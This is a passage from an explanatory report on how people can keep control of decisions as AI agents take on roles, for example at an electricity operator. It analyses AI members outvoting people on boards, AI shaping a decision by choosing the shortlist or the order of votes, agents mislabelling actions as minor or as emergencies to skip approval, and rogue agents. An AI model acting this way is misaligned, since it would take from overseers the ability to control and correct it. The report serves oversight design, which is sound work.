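Moon and Boudreaux propose a way to measure how much of a decision people still control. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a choice. A coalition, meaning any group of members, is decisive if its agreement settles the matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They suggest tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

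Suppose the electricity operator has a board of five that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so there are ten minimal coalitions. This is how they change as AI systems take over seats:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions with no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
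| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the AI systems can't decide anything without a human vote, but the people can overrule them only if all three people agree. With three AI members, the AI systems can decide by themselves if they all agree, and the people need at least one AI system's vote to decide anything.

Copies of one model would probably vote together. On a board of three people and two such copies, the AI members would need only one human vote to win. If each person decided independently and was equally likely to vote either way, at least one would side with the AI members seven times in eight, so the AI members would usually get what they wanted even though people held a majority of the seats.

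The third AI seat also affects whether people can reverse the change. If a five-member board chooses its own members by majority, the people on it can no longer vote out the AI members once AI systems hold three seats. In most companies the shareholders could still dismiss the whole board, so people would be unable to reverse the change only if AI systems controlled that decision as well.

Moon and Boudreaux call this mechanism AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain a share of the deciding power. The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so someone who tracked only size would miss the change. Size does help detect another mechanism, human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If two of the original five members retired and nobody replaced them, any two of the remaining three could decide.

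The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes two closely related cases. In a dictatorship, as the economist Kenneth Arrow defined it, society prefers one option to another whenever one particular person strictly prefers it. In what Allan Gibbard called a "liberum veto" oligarchy, a group gets its way when all its members agree, and any member can block the others.

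The composition of the coalitions matters at least as much as their number. A single coalition means that power is concentrated, but people may still hold it. Three human generals could form such a coalition. If it included both people and AI systems, each person would keep a veto, because no decision could be made without them. A board of five AI members that votes by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it is far from the formal end state, even though people have no say in its decisions.

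Even a committee's composition can mislead about how much control people keep. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a committee member with no opinions of his own, who adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three he is always on the winning side, which technically makes him a dictator even though he leads nobody. If an AI member faithfully copied a human colleague's preferences in the same way, a count of seats would overstate how much control people had lost. The count would understate the loss if a tired human member copied the AI system's recommendations.

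The model requires a list of the members who decide and the options they choose between. This is easy to make for a board but much harder for an economy, where millions of people influence a price and nobody votes. The model also hasn't yet produced a measurement of how much agency people have lost. In an interview published by RAND in June 2026, Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" for particular uses of AI. He suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have for decisions, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. But a falling override rate would be as ambiguous as a rising approval rate.

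### Control lost before the vote

Agenda control, the remaining mechanism Moon and Boudreaux describe, can operate even when every board member is human. Suppose an AI system narrows twenty investment plans to three, and the board votes on those. All ten minimal coalitions are entirely human, as they were before the company bought any AI.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all five members would rank the twenty plans in the same order. If the AI system shows them the plans they would rank 12th, 15th and 19th, they will all choose the 12th. The system can get any of the top eighteen plans chosen by showing it with two worse ones, so the board's votes rule out only the bottom two.

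The system can influence the board without trying to. If it picked three plans at random, the board's favourite would be missing from 85% of its shortlists. A good system would do far better, but the board would find it hard to tell because members don't see the plans it leaves out. For this reason, Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms.

Human consultants and civil servants have always had some power over which plans decision-makers see, and a board that read every plan in full would have little time for anything else. But an AI system could have this power over many more decisions. If many companies used the same model, it might also leave the same kind of plan off all their shortlists.

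Letting the members reject the whole list would help. If they think doing nothing is worse than their top six plans but better than the rest, only those six can win. In an emergency, however, doing nothing may be worse than every plan, and the right to reject the list would then offer no protection.

An AI system that hides nothing may still be able to influence a result through the order of the votes. Suppose three engineers are choosing between a new power line, a battery and more tree cutting:

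| Engineer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line | Battery | Trees |
| 2 | Battery | Trees | Line |
| 3 | Trees | Line | Battery |

Two of the three engineers prefer the line to the battery, two prefer the battery to tree cutting, and two prefer tree cutting to the line. If they vote first between the line and the battery, the line wins and then loses to tree cutting. If they start with the battery and tree cutting, the battery wins and then loses to the line. Whoever sets the order can choose the winner. This works only when a group's preferences run in a circle, which isn't true of every group, but an AI system that had read the engineers' emails might know when theirs do.

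### Control at the design stage

If people are too slow to judge each case, they may do better to focus on the system's design. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, makes this argument about weapons in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He imagines an intelligence report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who then see a white van have only weak clues, such as how it moves and what it is near. Santoro argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle use them too. A soldier who relies instead on intuition under stress has, in his view, a poor basis for deciding whether to kill someone.

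Any method of choosing targets will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes attack civilians, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Santoro thinks military doctrine and accountable leaders should set this balance in advance. Soldiers in the field would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, rather than overrule it on individual targets. He would hold designers, buyers and commanders responsible to different degrees, just as military law already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence.

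The electricity operator faces a similar tradeoff when its agents suspect that a line is about to fail. Suppose that disconnecting the line cuts off 1,000 homes, while leaving it connected cuts off 20,000 if it fails. If every home counts the same, the agents should disconnect the line once the chance of failure exceeds 5%. If disconnecting it would also cut off a small hospital, and the engineers decide that the hospital counts as much as 3,000 homes, the threshold rises to 20%. The engineers can take a month to decide how much the hospital counts, and the agents will then use that figure in thousands of decisions that each take milliseconds. This gives the engineers far more influence than approving actions they have no time to read.

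Santoro's argument is strongest in the situation he specifies, where the person has no more information than the system. But people often know something the system doesn't. For example, an engineer may have just heard by phone that a repair crew is working on the line. Petrov's doubts about a five-missile attack also came from outside the warning system.

Santoro answers the objection that battles are too varied for a model to learn by arguing that if a situation is too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data, one person under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. That may well be true when both have to act immediately. But a person who realises that she doesn't understand what is happening can hold back. An AI system can follow a rule to hold back in new situations only if it recognises that the situation is new. Forty copies of one model might also all make the same mistake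 at the same time.

Rules that limit what agents can do may help even when nobody has foreseen the exact situation. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues list unconstrained actions among the conditions under which the spread of AI could make an electricity grid less efficient (*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, 2025). Limiting actions would remove that condition, although one company's limits don't bind other companies.

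Control by design also depends on people doing the designing. Suppose an agent drafts 300 pages of switching rules and the engineers have a week to approve them. The figure of 3,000 homes for a hospital might be in an appendix that nobody reads. The agent would then have agenda control over the rules, which is more serious than agenda control over one investment. If the agent revises the rules every hour, the engineers will have little more time for each revision than they once had for each switching action.

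Some military writers see this happening higher up the chain of command. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe AI systems that began as tools for analysis and increasingly direct what the human–machine team does. *AI as Strategist* (2026) warns that when strategy starts to move at machine speed, human decision-makers may become "helpless observers". Santoro's proposal relies on human judgment at that level to set the limits for everything below, so it would fail if AI systems made strategy too quickly for people to follow.

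Even if people kept full control of the rules, they would still disagree about who should set them and whose preferences should win. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes, as a first step, treating a deployed AI system as a method of combining many people's preferences, which researchers could then judge by the standards of social choice theory. No such method will be perfect. Arrow's theorem shows that with more than two options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few conditions that each look modest.

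### Getting control back

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the end state in the model. The AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. The last two reasons could keep the electricity operator dependent on its agents even if they obeyed every instruction.

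The evidence on lost skills is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. One engineer who has forgotten how to plan a switching sequence can relearn it from a colleague, but relearning would be much harder if the whole profession had forgotten. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which good decisions need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. In their model, people who make the effort to learn for themselves also add to the shared knowledge. When an AI agent supplies good answers, each person has less reason to make that effort, so the shared knowledge shrinks.

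According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. There can also be a tipping point below which the community no longer sustains its general knowledge. The result is theoretical and comes from a working paper, and nobody has shown that engineering is near such a point. If the model applies to engineering, excellent agents could make control harder to recover than mediocre ones, because people who use mediocre agents have a reason to stay in practice.

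The cost of removing a system can rise even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose an operator suspects that its agents have a fault that would cause $50 million of damage, and shutting them down would prevent all of it. The operator should shut them down if the probability of the fault multiplied by $50 million is greater than the cost of the shutdown.

| Year | Who could run the network | Cost of shutdown | Worth it if the chance of the fault is above |
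|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineers who ran it last year | $500,000 | 1% |
| 5 | A few engineers, slowly | $20 million | 40% |
| 10 | Nobody, so some districts go dark | $60 million | Never |

The off switch works as well in the tenth year as it did in the first, but the company would lose money by using it, even if it were certain of the fault. Its managers would probably try to repair the agents while they were running, as Knight Capital's staff did with their trading system. The calculation assumes that the damage stays at $50 million, but the harm the agents could do would grow as they took over more of the network, and a shutdown might become worthwhile again.

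People also have to know which system to shut down. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need for the international response. This can take time in practice. OpenAI needed nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

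If agents had spread to machines all over the world, the remaining options would be drastic. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer considers shutting down the internet and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a huge area. Either could disable hospitals, payments and electricity, so a government would have to believe the agents were about to do something worse before using one.

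A country that could manage without its agents for a month would have an easier decision. This is a good reason to take seriously the argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

### Law, ownership, electricity and chips

People start with considerable advantages. They write the laws, and AI systems generally cannot own property or sign contracts in their own name. An infrastructure operator's shareholders can dismiss its board, and its regulator can revoke its licence. In Britain, a court can put a failing electricity network company into special administration, which replaces the people in charge while the power stays on. This avoids the worst problem with an off switch, which is that using it stops the service.

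AI systems also need chips and electricity. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres draw as much power as a city. A government that wanted fewer agents could restrict new chips. In an emergency, it could cut the power to a data centre, and being faster than people would not help the agents there keep running.

People used some of this control in 2026, when OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its internal tests. The decision was probably expensive for the company, but it was relatively easy because no hospital or power station depended on the model.

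These advantages are a serious objection to any account in which people simply lose control over time. But different people hold them and would have to use them together. One country may restrict chips while another sells them, and shareholders who profit from the agents have little reason to vote against them. This is part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could gradually be disempowered, since people can keep every legal right and still find the consequences of using it too much to bear.

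People's advantages over AI systems can also depend on those same systems. The electricity operator can disconnect a data centre as it would any other customer. But if the agents that balance the network run there, engineers will have to balance the network by hand as soon as they disconnect the data centre.

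## Ways to keep time for human decisions, and what they cost

Engineers who regularly balance the network by hand have a real choice about whether to disconnect that data centre. Such practice is one of several ways to keep human decisions possible. Most of the others slow the agents down or send fewer decisions to people, and all of them cost money or reduce speed.

### Making only grave actions wait

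A company can require human approval only for those agent actions that could do serious or lasting harm. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other agencies. The guidance recommends sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Its examples of actions that need approval include resetting a system and deleting critical records.

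The fictional electricity operator's thousand agents make 4,000 requests an hour. Checking them all properly would take 200 reviewers, but the operator has only 50. Suppose its engineers decide that nine requests in ten are for small actions that are easy to undo, such as moving a few streets to a line with plenty of spare capacity, and let those go ahead at once. Checking the other 400 an hour takes only 20 reviewers at three minutes per request. The 50 reviewers could instead spend six minutes per request and still have a fifth of their time free.

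This works only if the engineers are willing to classify most actions as safe. If they cautiously put 40% in the grave group, they would need 80 reviewers, and requests would pile up again.

It also depends on sorting the harmful requests correctly. Suppose four requests an hour would do serious harm, and careful reviewers catch nine in ten of the harmful ones they see.

| Harmful requests placed in the grave group | Stopped per hour | Missed per hour |
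|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Even in the last row, sorting stops more harmful requests than checking a random quarter of all requests, which would stop one an hour at best. But a single sorting mistake can be very serious, because nobody looks at the action.

An agent can sometimes undo a command without undoing its effect. Suppose the operator's list marks a certain switch as safe to open because an agent can close it again in two seconds. In July a repair crew takes the waterworks' second power supply out of service, and nobody updates the list. An agent opens the switch to relieve a warm cable, and the waterworks' pumps stop. An engineer closes the switch after twenty minutes, but by then the pressure in the mains has fallen far enough to let in dirty water, and 60,000 people have to boil their water for three days.

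Engineers must therefore classify each action by its effects under current conditions, which is much more work than listing commands. CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that models of an industrial process can drift over time. A list of safe actions can go out of date in the same way.

Designers or operators, rather than the agents, should decide when an action needs approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. This matters most when an agent's objective penalises waiting, because the agent would score better by calling an action minor and skipping approval. Small actions can also add up to a large one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish planning a logical unit of work before showing it to the reviewer, who would then see six small switching actions, for example, as one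 plan.

### Mandatory delays

A company can also make its reviewers slow down. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) proposes keeping the approve button inactive for a set time after a request appears, to keep reviewers from approving by reflex. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Naito runs a company that advises on AI governance.

A 30-second lock wastes no staff time if reviewers spend it reading. If they have already made up their minds, a lock on the 400 grave requests wastes up to 200 minutes of staff time an hour, or the time of three or four reviewers. A lock on all 4,000 requests would waste the time of up to 33 reviewers.

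Some experimental evidence supports delays. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a nutrition task with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to wait 30 seconds for its suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. Together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than showing them the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction would tend to remove them. The experiment was short, and reviewers may get used to a delay after a thousand requests.

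Mitchell and colleagues favour having reviewers record their own view first, partly because this leaves evidence for a later audit. The drawback is that reviewers do the work the agent was supposed to save them. They also suggest asking reviewers a question at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change their mind. Stanford Law School's *Cognitive Escrow*, an opinion piece without data, makes a related case for prompting people to reconsider what they asked while they wait for an AI system to reply.

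Another kind of delay gives people time to veto an action before it takes effect. The delay has to be longer than the human decision time, so two minutes' notice is too short for a five-minute check. Somebody also has to be watching, because if an agent announces an action at 4 a.m. and nobody sees the message, the action goes ahead without review.

The system could instead cancel any action that nobody approves. This default makes sense for deleting records, but not for relieving an overheating power line, where waiting may cause damage. The operator would need an exception for emergencies, and agents that score better by acting quickly might classify more and more faults as emergencies.

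### Limiting AI output to what people can review

Naito's main proposal is to limit AI output to the amount that people can review. The argument assumes that the law holds people responsible for what AI systems do, that a person can check only so much in a day, and that commercial pressure keeps increasing output. Naito treats the first two as fixed, which leaves only output to adjust:

permitted output = min(possible output, human review capacity)

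This would mean limiting how many cases each reviewer may approve per day and banning bulk approval. Naito also suggests limiting the share of a process that AI may handle.

Naito expects a cap to remain necessary even as AI improves. Reviewers check less carefully as a system becomes more accurate, and the chance of a mistake never reaches zero, so expected losses keep growing with output. Unnoticed mistakes bring no fines or lawsuits, so a company may get no warning until one comes to light and investigators find many more like it. Naito concludes that as AI becomes more capable, organisations will give it less autonomy where mistakes are very costly.

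The preprint contains no data or simulation, and its argument has gaps. Benefits grow with output as well as losses, and a million useful switching actions may far outweigh the harm from a few mistakes. A company can also change things other than output. The electricity operator could hire more reviewers, or limit how much of the network each agent can reach so that a mistake does less damage.

Naito restricts the proposal to high-stakes decisions that no program can reliably check, such as those in diplomacy or advanced medicine. Much of the operator's switching doesn't qualify, because ordinary software can calculate whether a plan would overload a line. Some still would, because the software can't detect a crew working on the line that somebody forgot to report.

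The prediction that companies will use AI less is also doubtful. The software company that doubled its output let the share of changes reviewed by humans fall, and kept producing more. Its mistakes were easier to undo than those Naito worries about, but its example shows that a company can respond to a shortage of reviewers by reviewing less.

A cap is much less restrictive when combined with sorting. The operator's 50 reviewers, at 20 checks an hour each, can support 250 agents if every action needs approval and 2,500 if only one in ten does. Neither figure leaves slack for a busy hour.

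Naito would ban batch approval, while Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions together, but both can be right. An engineer may understand a plan better by examining its six steps together, whereas one who ticks a box beside sixty unrelated requests has probably read few of them. A rule could allow people to review related actions together and forbid them from approving unrelated ones in a batch, though software would have to identify which actions are related.

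The most serious objection is that a company that adopts a cap when its rivals don't may lose customers to them because they are faster, as in the earlier example of two payment companies. Naito concedes that adoption depends on market conditions, and that some companies will accept a 0.1% chance of a serious accident for the gains they make the rest of the time. The risk of losing customers is much greater for a payment company than for an electricity network, whose customers can't switch to another network. In a competitive industry, a regulator would probably have to impose the cap on every company.

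A regulator would also have to choose what to cap. If it caps requests, companies may make each request cover more work, and if it caps agents, they may run fewer but faster ones.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts a system automatically at a set limit, so nobody has to notice or understand the fault first. For example, a simple program could freeze the operator's agents in a district after 20 switching actions within a minute. If the agents were taking ten actions a second, the program would stop them after two seconds, and an engineer could take her usual five minutes to check.

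The evidence from finance is mixed. The trading pause of 2010 seems to have helped, but China's stock exchanges had trouble with a new rule in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a major share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. They thought it had encouraged traders to sell before a halt locked them in.

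The limit is hard to set. A breaker with a 1 in 10,000 chance of tripping wrongly in any minute would do so about 53 times a year, and managers might respond by raising the limit until it protected very little. Storms would also trip it, because many lines fail at once, and the operator most needs fast switching then. A high limit also misses slow damage, since an agent that makes ten bad decisions a day would never reach 20 in a minute.

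Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone must anticipate what should trigger an automatic stop, which is difficult when agents work in unfamiliar situations. They also doubt that people can always undo an agent's work, because there may be no safe earlier state to return to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several automatic limits, including cutting an agent's permissions and pausing it when it behaves unusually. They also want systems to keep part of their service running when something fails, which would make a halt less disruptive.

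A company's circuit breaker can stop only the systems that the company controls. Reid and colleagues describe how an organisation that governs all the agents in a system can act on the whole system, but can no longer do so once other organisations' agents are involved. The operator could freeze its own agents and still face problems caused by the agents of a company that manages thousands of household batteries.

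### AI reviewers that pass cases to people

The operator could also have an AI system check every request and pass the doubtful ones to people. If it flagged 5% of the 4,000 requests an hour, ten people could properly check the resulting 200. AI reviewers can be good at catching dangerous requests. In the Claude Code test, the automatic classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

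The number of AI reviewers matters less than whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses a tenth of the harmful requests, and people catch everything it flags. In the second row of the table, half of the harmful requests come from a mistake that every copy of the model makes, so all the AI reviewers miss them.

| | Missed per hour with one AI reviewer | With two AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
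| Separate mistakes | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Half the mistakes in common | 2.2 | 2.02 |

A second AI reviewer cuts the misses by 90% in the first row and by only 8% in the second. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve them when the stakes are high. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems. Independence is the expensive part, because the operator may have to pay for another developer's model. Even that model may have been trained on much of the same data. A conventional program that calculates the load on each line would probably have less in common with the agents than another language model would.

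Somebody also has to check the AI reviewer. Suppose it makes 0.4 misses an hour, as in the first row, and people examine 100 of the 3,800 unflagged requests each hour. This would take five reviewers, who would find one miss every 95 hours on average. Planting known errors among the requests would reveal an unreliable reviewer much sooner, but only for the kinds of error planted. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same test for human reviewers, with a break, a change of task or retraining for those who miss too many. They warn that managers could use the results to judge staff, and reviewers might then learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

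A good result today may not last. Reid and colleagues note that some ways of overseeing agents rely on properties of current models that future models may lack. The operator would have to repeat its tests whenever it replaced the agents or the AI reviewer, and people would need to keep the authority to reject a new version.

### Requiring people in grave decisions

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, including those about critical infrastructure. In their model, every group able to settle a matter would have to include a minimum number of people. They don't specify the number because they think it should depend on how reversible the decisions are and what makes them legitimate in each field.

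On the operator's board of five, three AI members could outvote two people. If every decision also needed two human votes, the AI members couldn't decide anything alone, and each of the two people would have a veto. That would protect human control, but the board couldn't act if either person was ill or disagreed. The operator could appoint more people or name substitutes, but it would have to pay them and give them time to follow the business.

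A minimum number of people is easy to check, and rules requiring two pilots or a licensed reactor operator have lasted for decades. But pilots and operators are trained and have a job to do during the flight or shift, while a person who joins a board only to satisfy the rule may approve whatever the AI members recommend. Naito borrows the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a system they have little control over. A participation rule could make this worse by ensuring that there is always a person to blame for a bad decision.

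Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the work they approve, and that employers should drop targets that reward volume. The electricity operator could, for instance, stop paying its engineers a bonus for short queues. A rule about how people vote doesn't control which options reach them, so the operator would also need to check separately which plans its AI system leaves out.

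### Practising without the agents

People can use an off switch more freely if they know how to run the service afterwards. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI.

The operator could have its engineers run each district by hand for one day a month. The agents would lose about 3% of their working time, and on those days customers might wait nine minutes instead of four after a fault. The operator would also have to employ more engineers than it needs on an ordinary day, which is probably the largest drawback.

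In return, shutting the agents down would remain a real option. In the earlier example, a shutdown in the tenth year cost more than the $50 million of damage it could prevent. If practice kept that cost to $5 million, stopping the agents would be worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeded 10%.

In December 2015, hackers took control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within several hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the companies still had people who knew how to work without the automated controls, and the network was simple enough to run manually.

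A drill on a calm day is easier than a storm, so the operator would also have to practise in bad conditions, which puts customers at some risk. It could use a simulator for the most dangerous cases, but engineers using a simulator won't discover that a substation key is missing. If agents allow the company to run its lines much closer to their limits, even well-practised engineers may have to cut off some customers to keep the network stable. The company could avoid this by keeping spare capacity, which would raise everyone's bills.

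### What the official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the main legal requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity and water. The text quoted by Gardhouse and colleagues requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to stay alert to automation bias.

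The article doesn't specify how many minutes a person must have. An engineer who needs five minutes to understand an action that takes effect in one second can hardly oversee it effectively, so the article implies that she needs enough time. But a provider could argue that a stop button is proportionate, even if nobody could press it before the first harmful action. The article's general wording also allows human-on-the-loop arrangements, in which the system acts first.

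A second gap lies between the company that supplies a system and the one that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring the supplier to build in oversight measures or specify them, without clearly requiring the user to carry them out. The user must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks appear. On this reading, a supplier could recommend 200 reviewers and the electricity operator could employ only 50.

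The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, partly because the technical standards that would explain them were late. Those standards could include more detail about time for human decisions, but they may not set a minimum, since the ones on accuracy describe how to measure it without setting a required level.

The guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026) and its partners released on 1 May is stricter about time in one respect. It recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them, so the action waits however long the person takes. It also recommends being able to monitor and interrupt an agent as it works, and setting it to stop and ask when it is uncertain. But it sets no minimum review time, so a company could follow the advice on approval and still give each request 45 seconds.

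The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out using them for much of the electricity operator's switching. This is advice rather than law, and the agencies may not intend the restriction to be permanent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in July that organisations should begin with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy. An operator that followed this advice would need a way to decide when its engineers were ready to supervise more agents. The number of planted errors the engineers catch might be a better guide than the number of months without an accident.

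### Slowing down together

A company that slows down alone may lose business, but the risk is smaller if its rivals slow down too. A reliable agreement to slow down would let the two payment companies keep their reviewers. AI developers could face a similar choice about how quickly to train and release new models, and the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is part of a wider debate about whether they should pace their work collectively.

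OpenAI paused access to its long-running internal model and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both over safety problems. These decisions are evidence that developers can slow down despite competition. They are weaker evidence that rivals could keep to an agreement for years, because one company made both decisions in response to problems with its own models.

An agreement would need a way to check that each company was complying, and probably a penalty for breaking it. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because it often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Governments could help by setting common limits or permitting a narrow safety agreement. The US president opposes slowing AI development, which makes a binding American agreement much less likely for now. Developers in other countries might not join, but a slowdown among a few leading companies could still gain some time if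 the others were well behind.

A six-month pause in training new models would mostly help with slow decisions. A regulator could write a rule on review times, or the electricity operator could hire and train more engineers. But the agents already on the operator's network would keep working at the same speed during the pause, and its reviewers would be just as overloaded.
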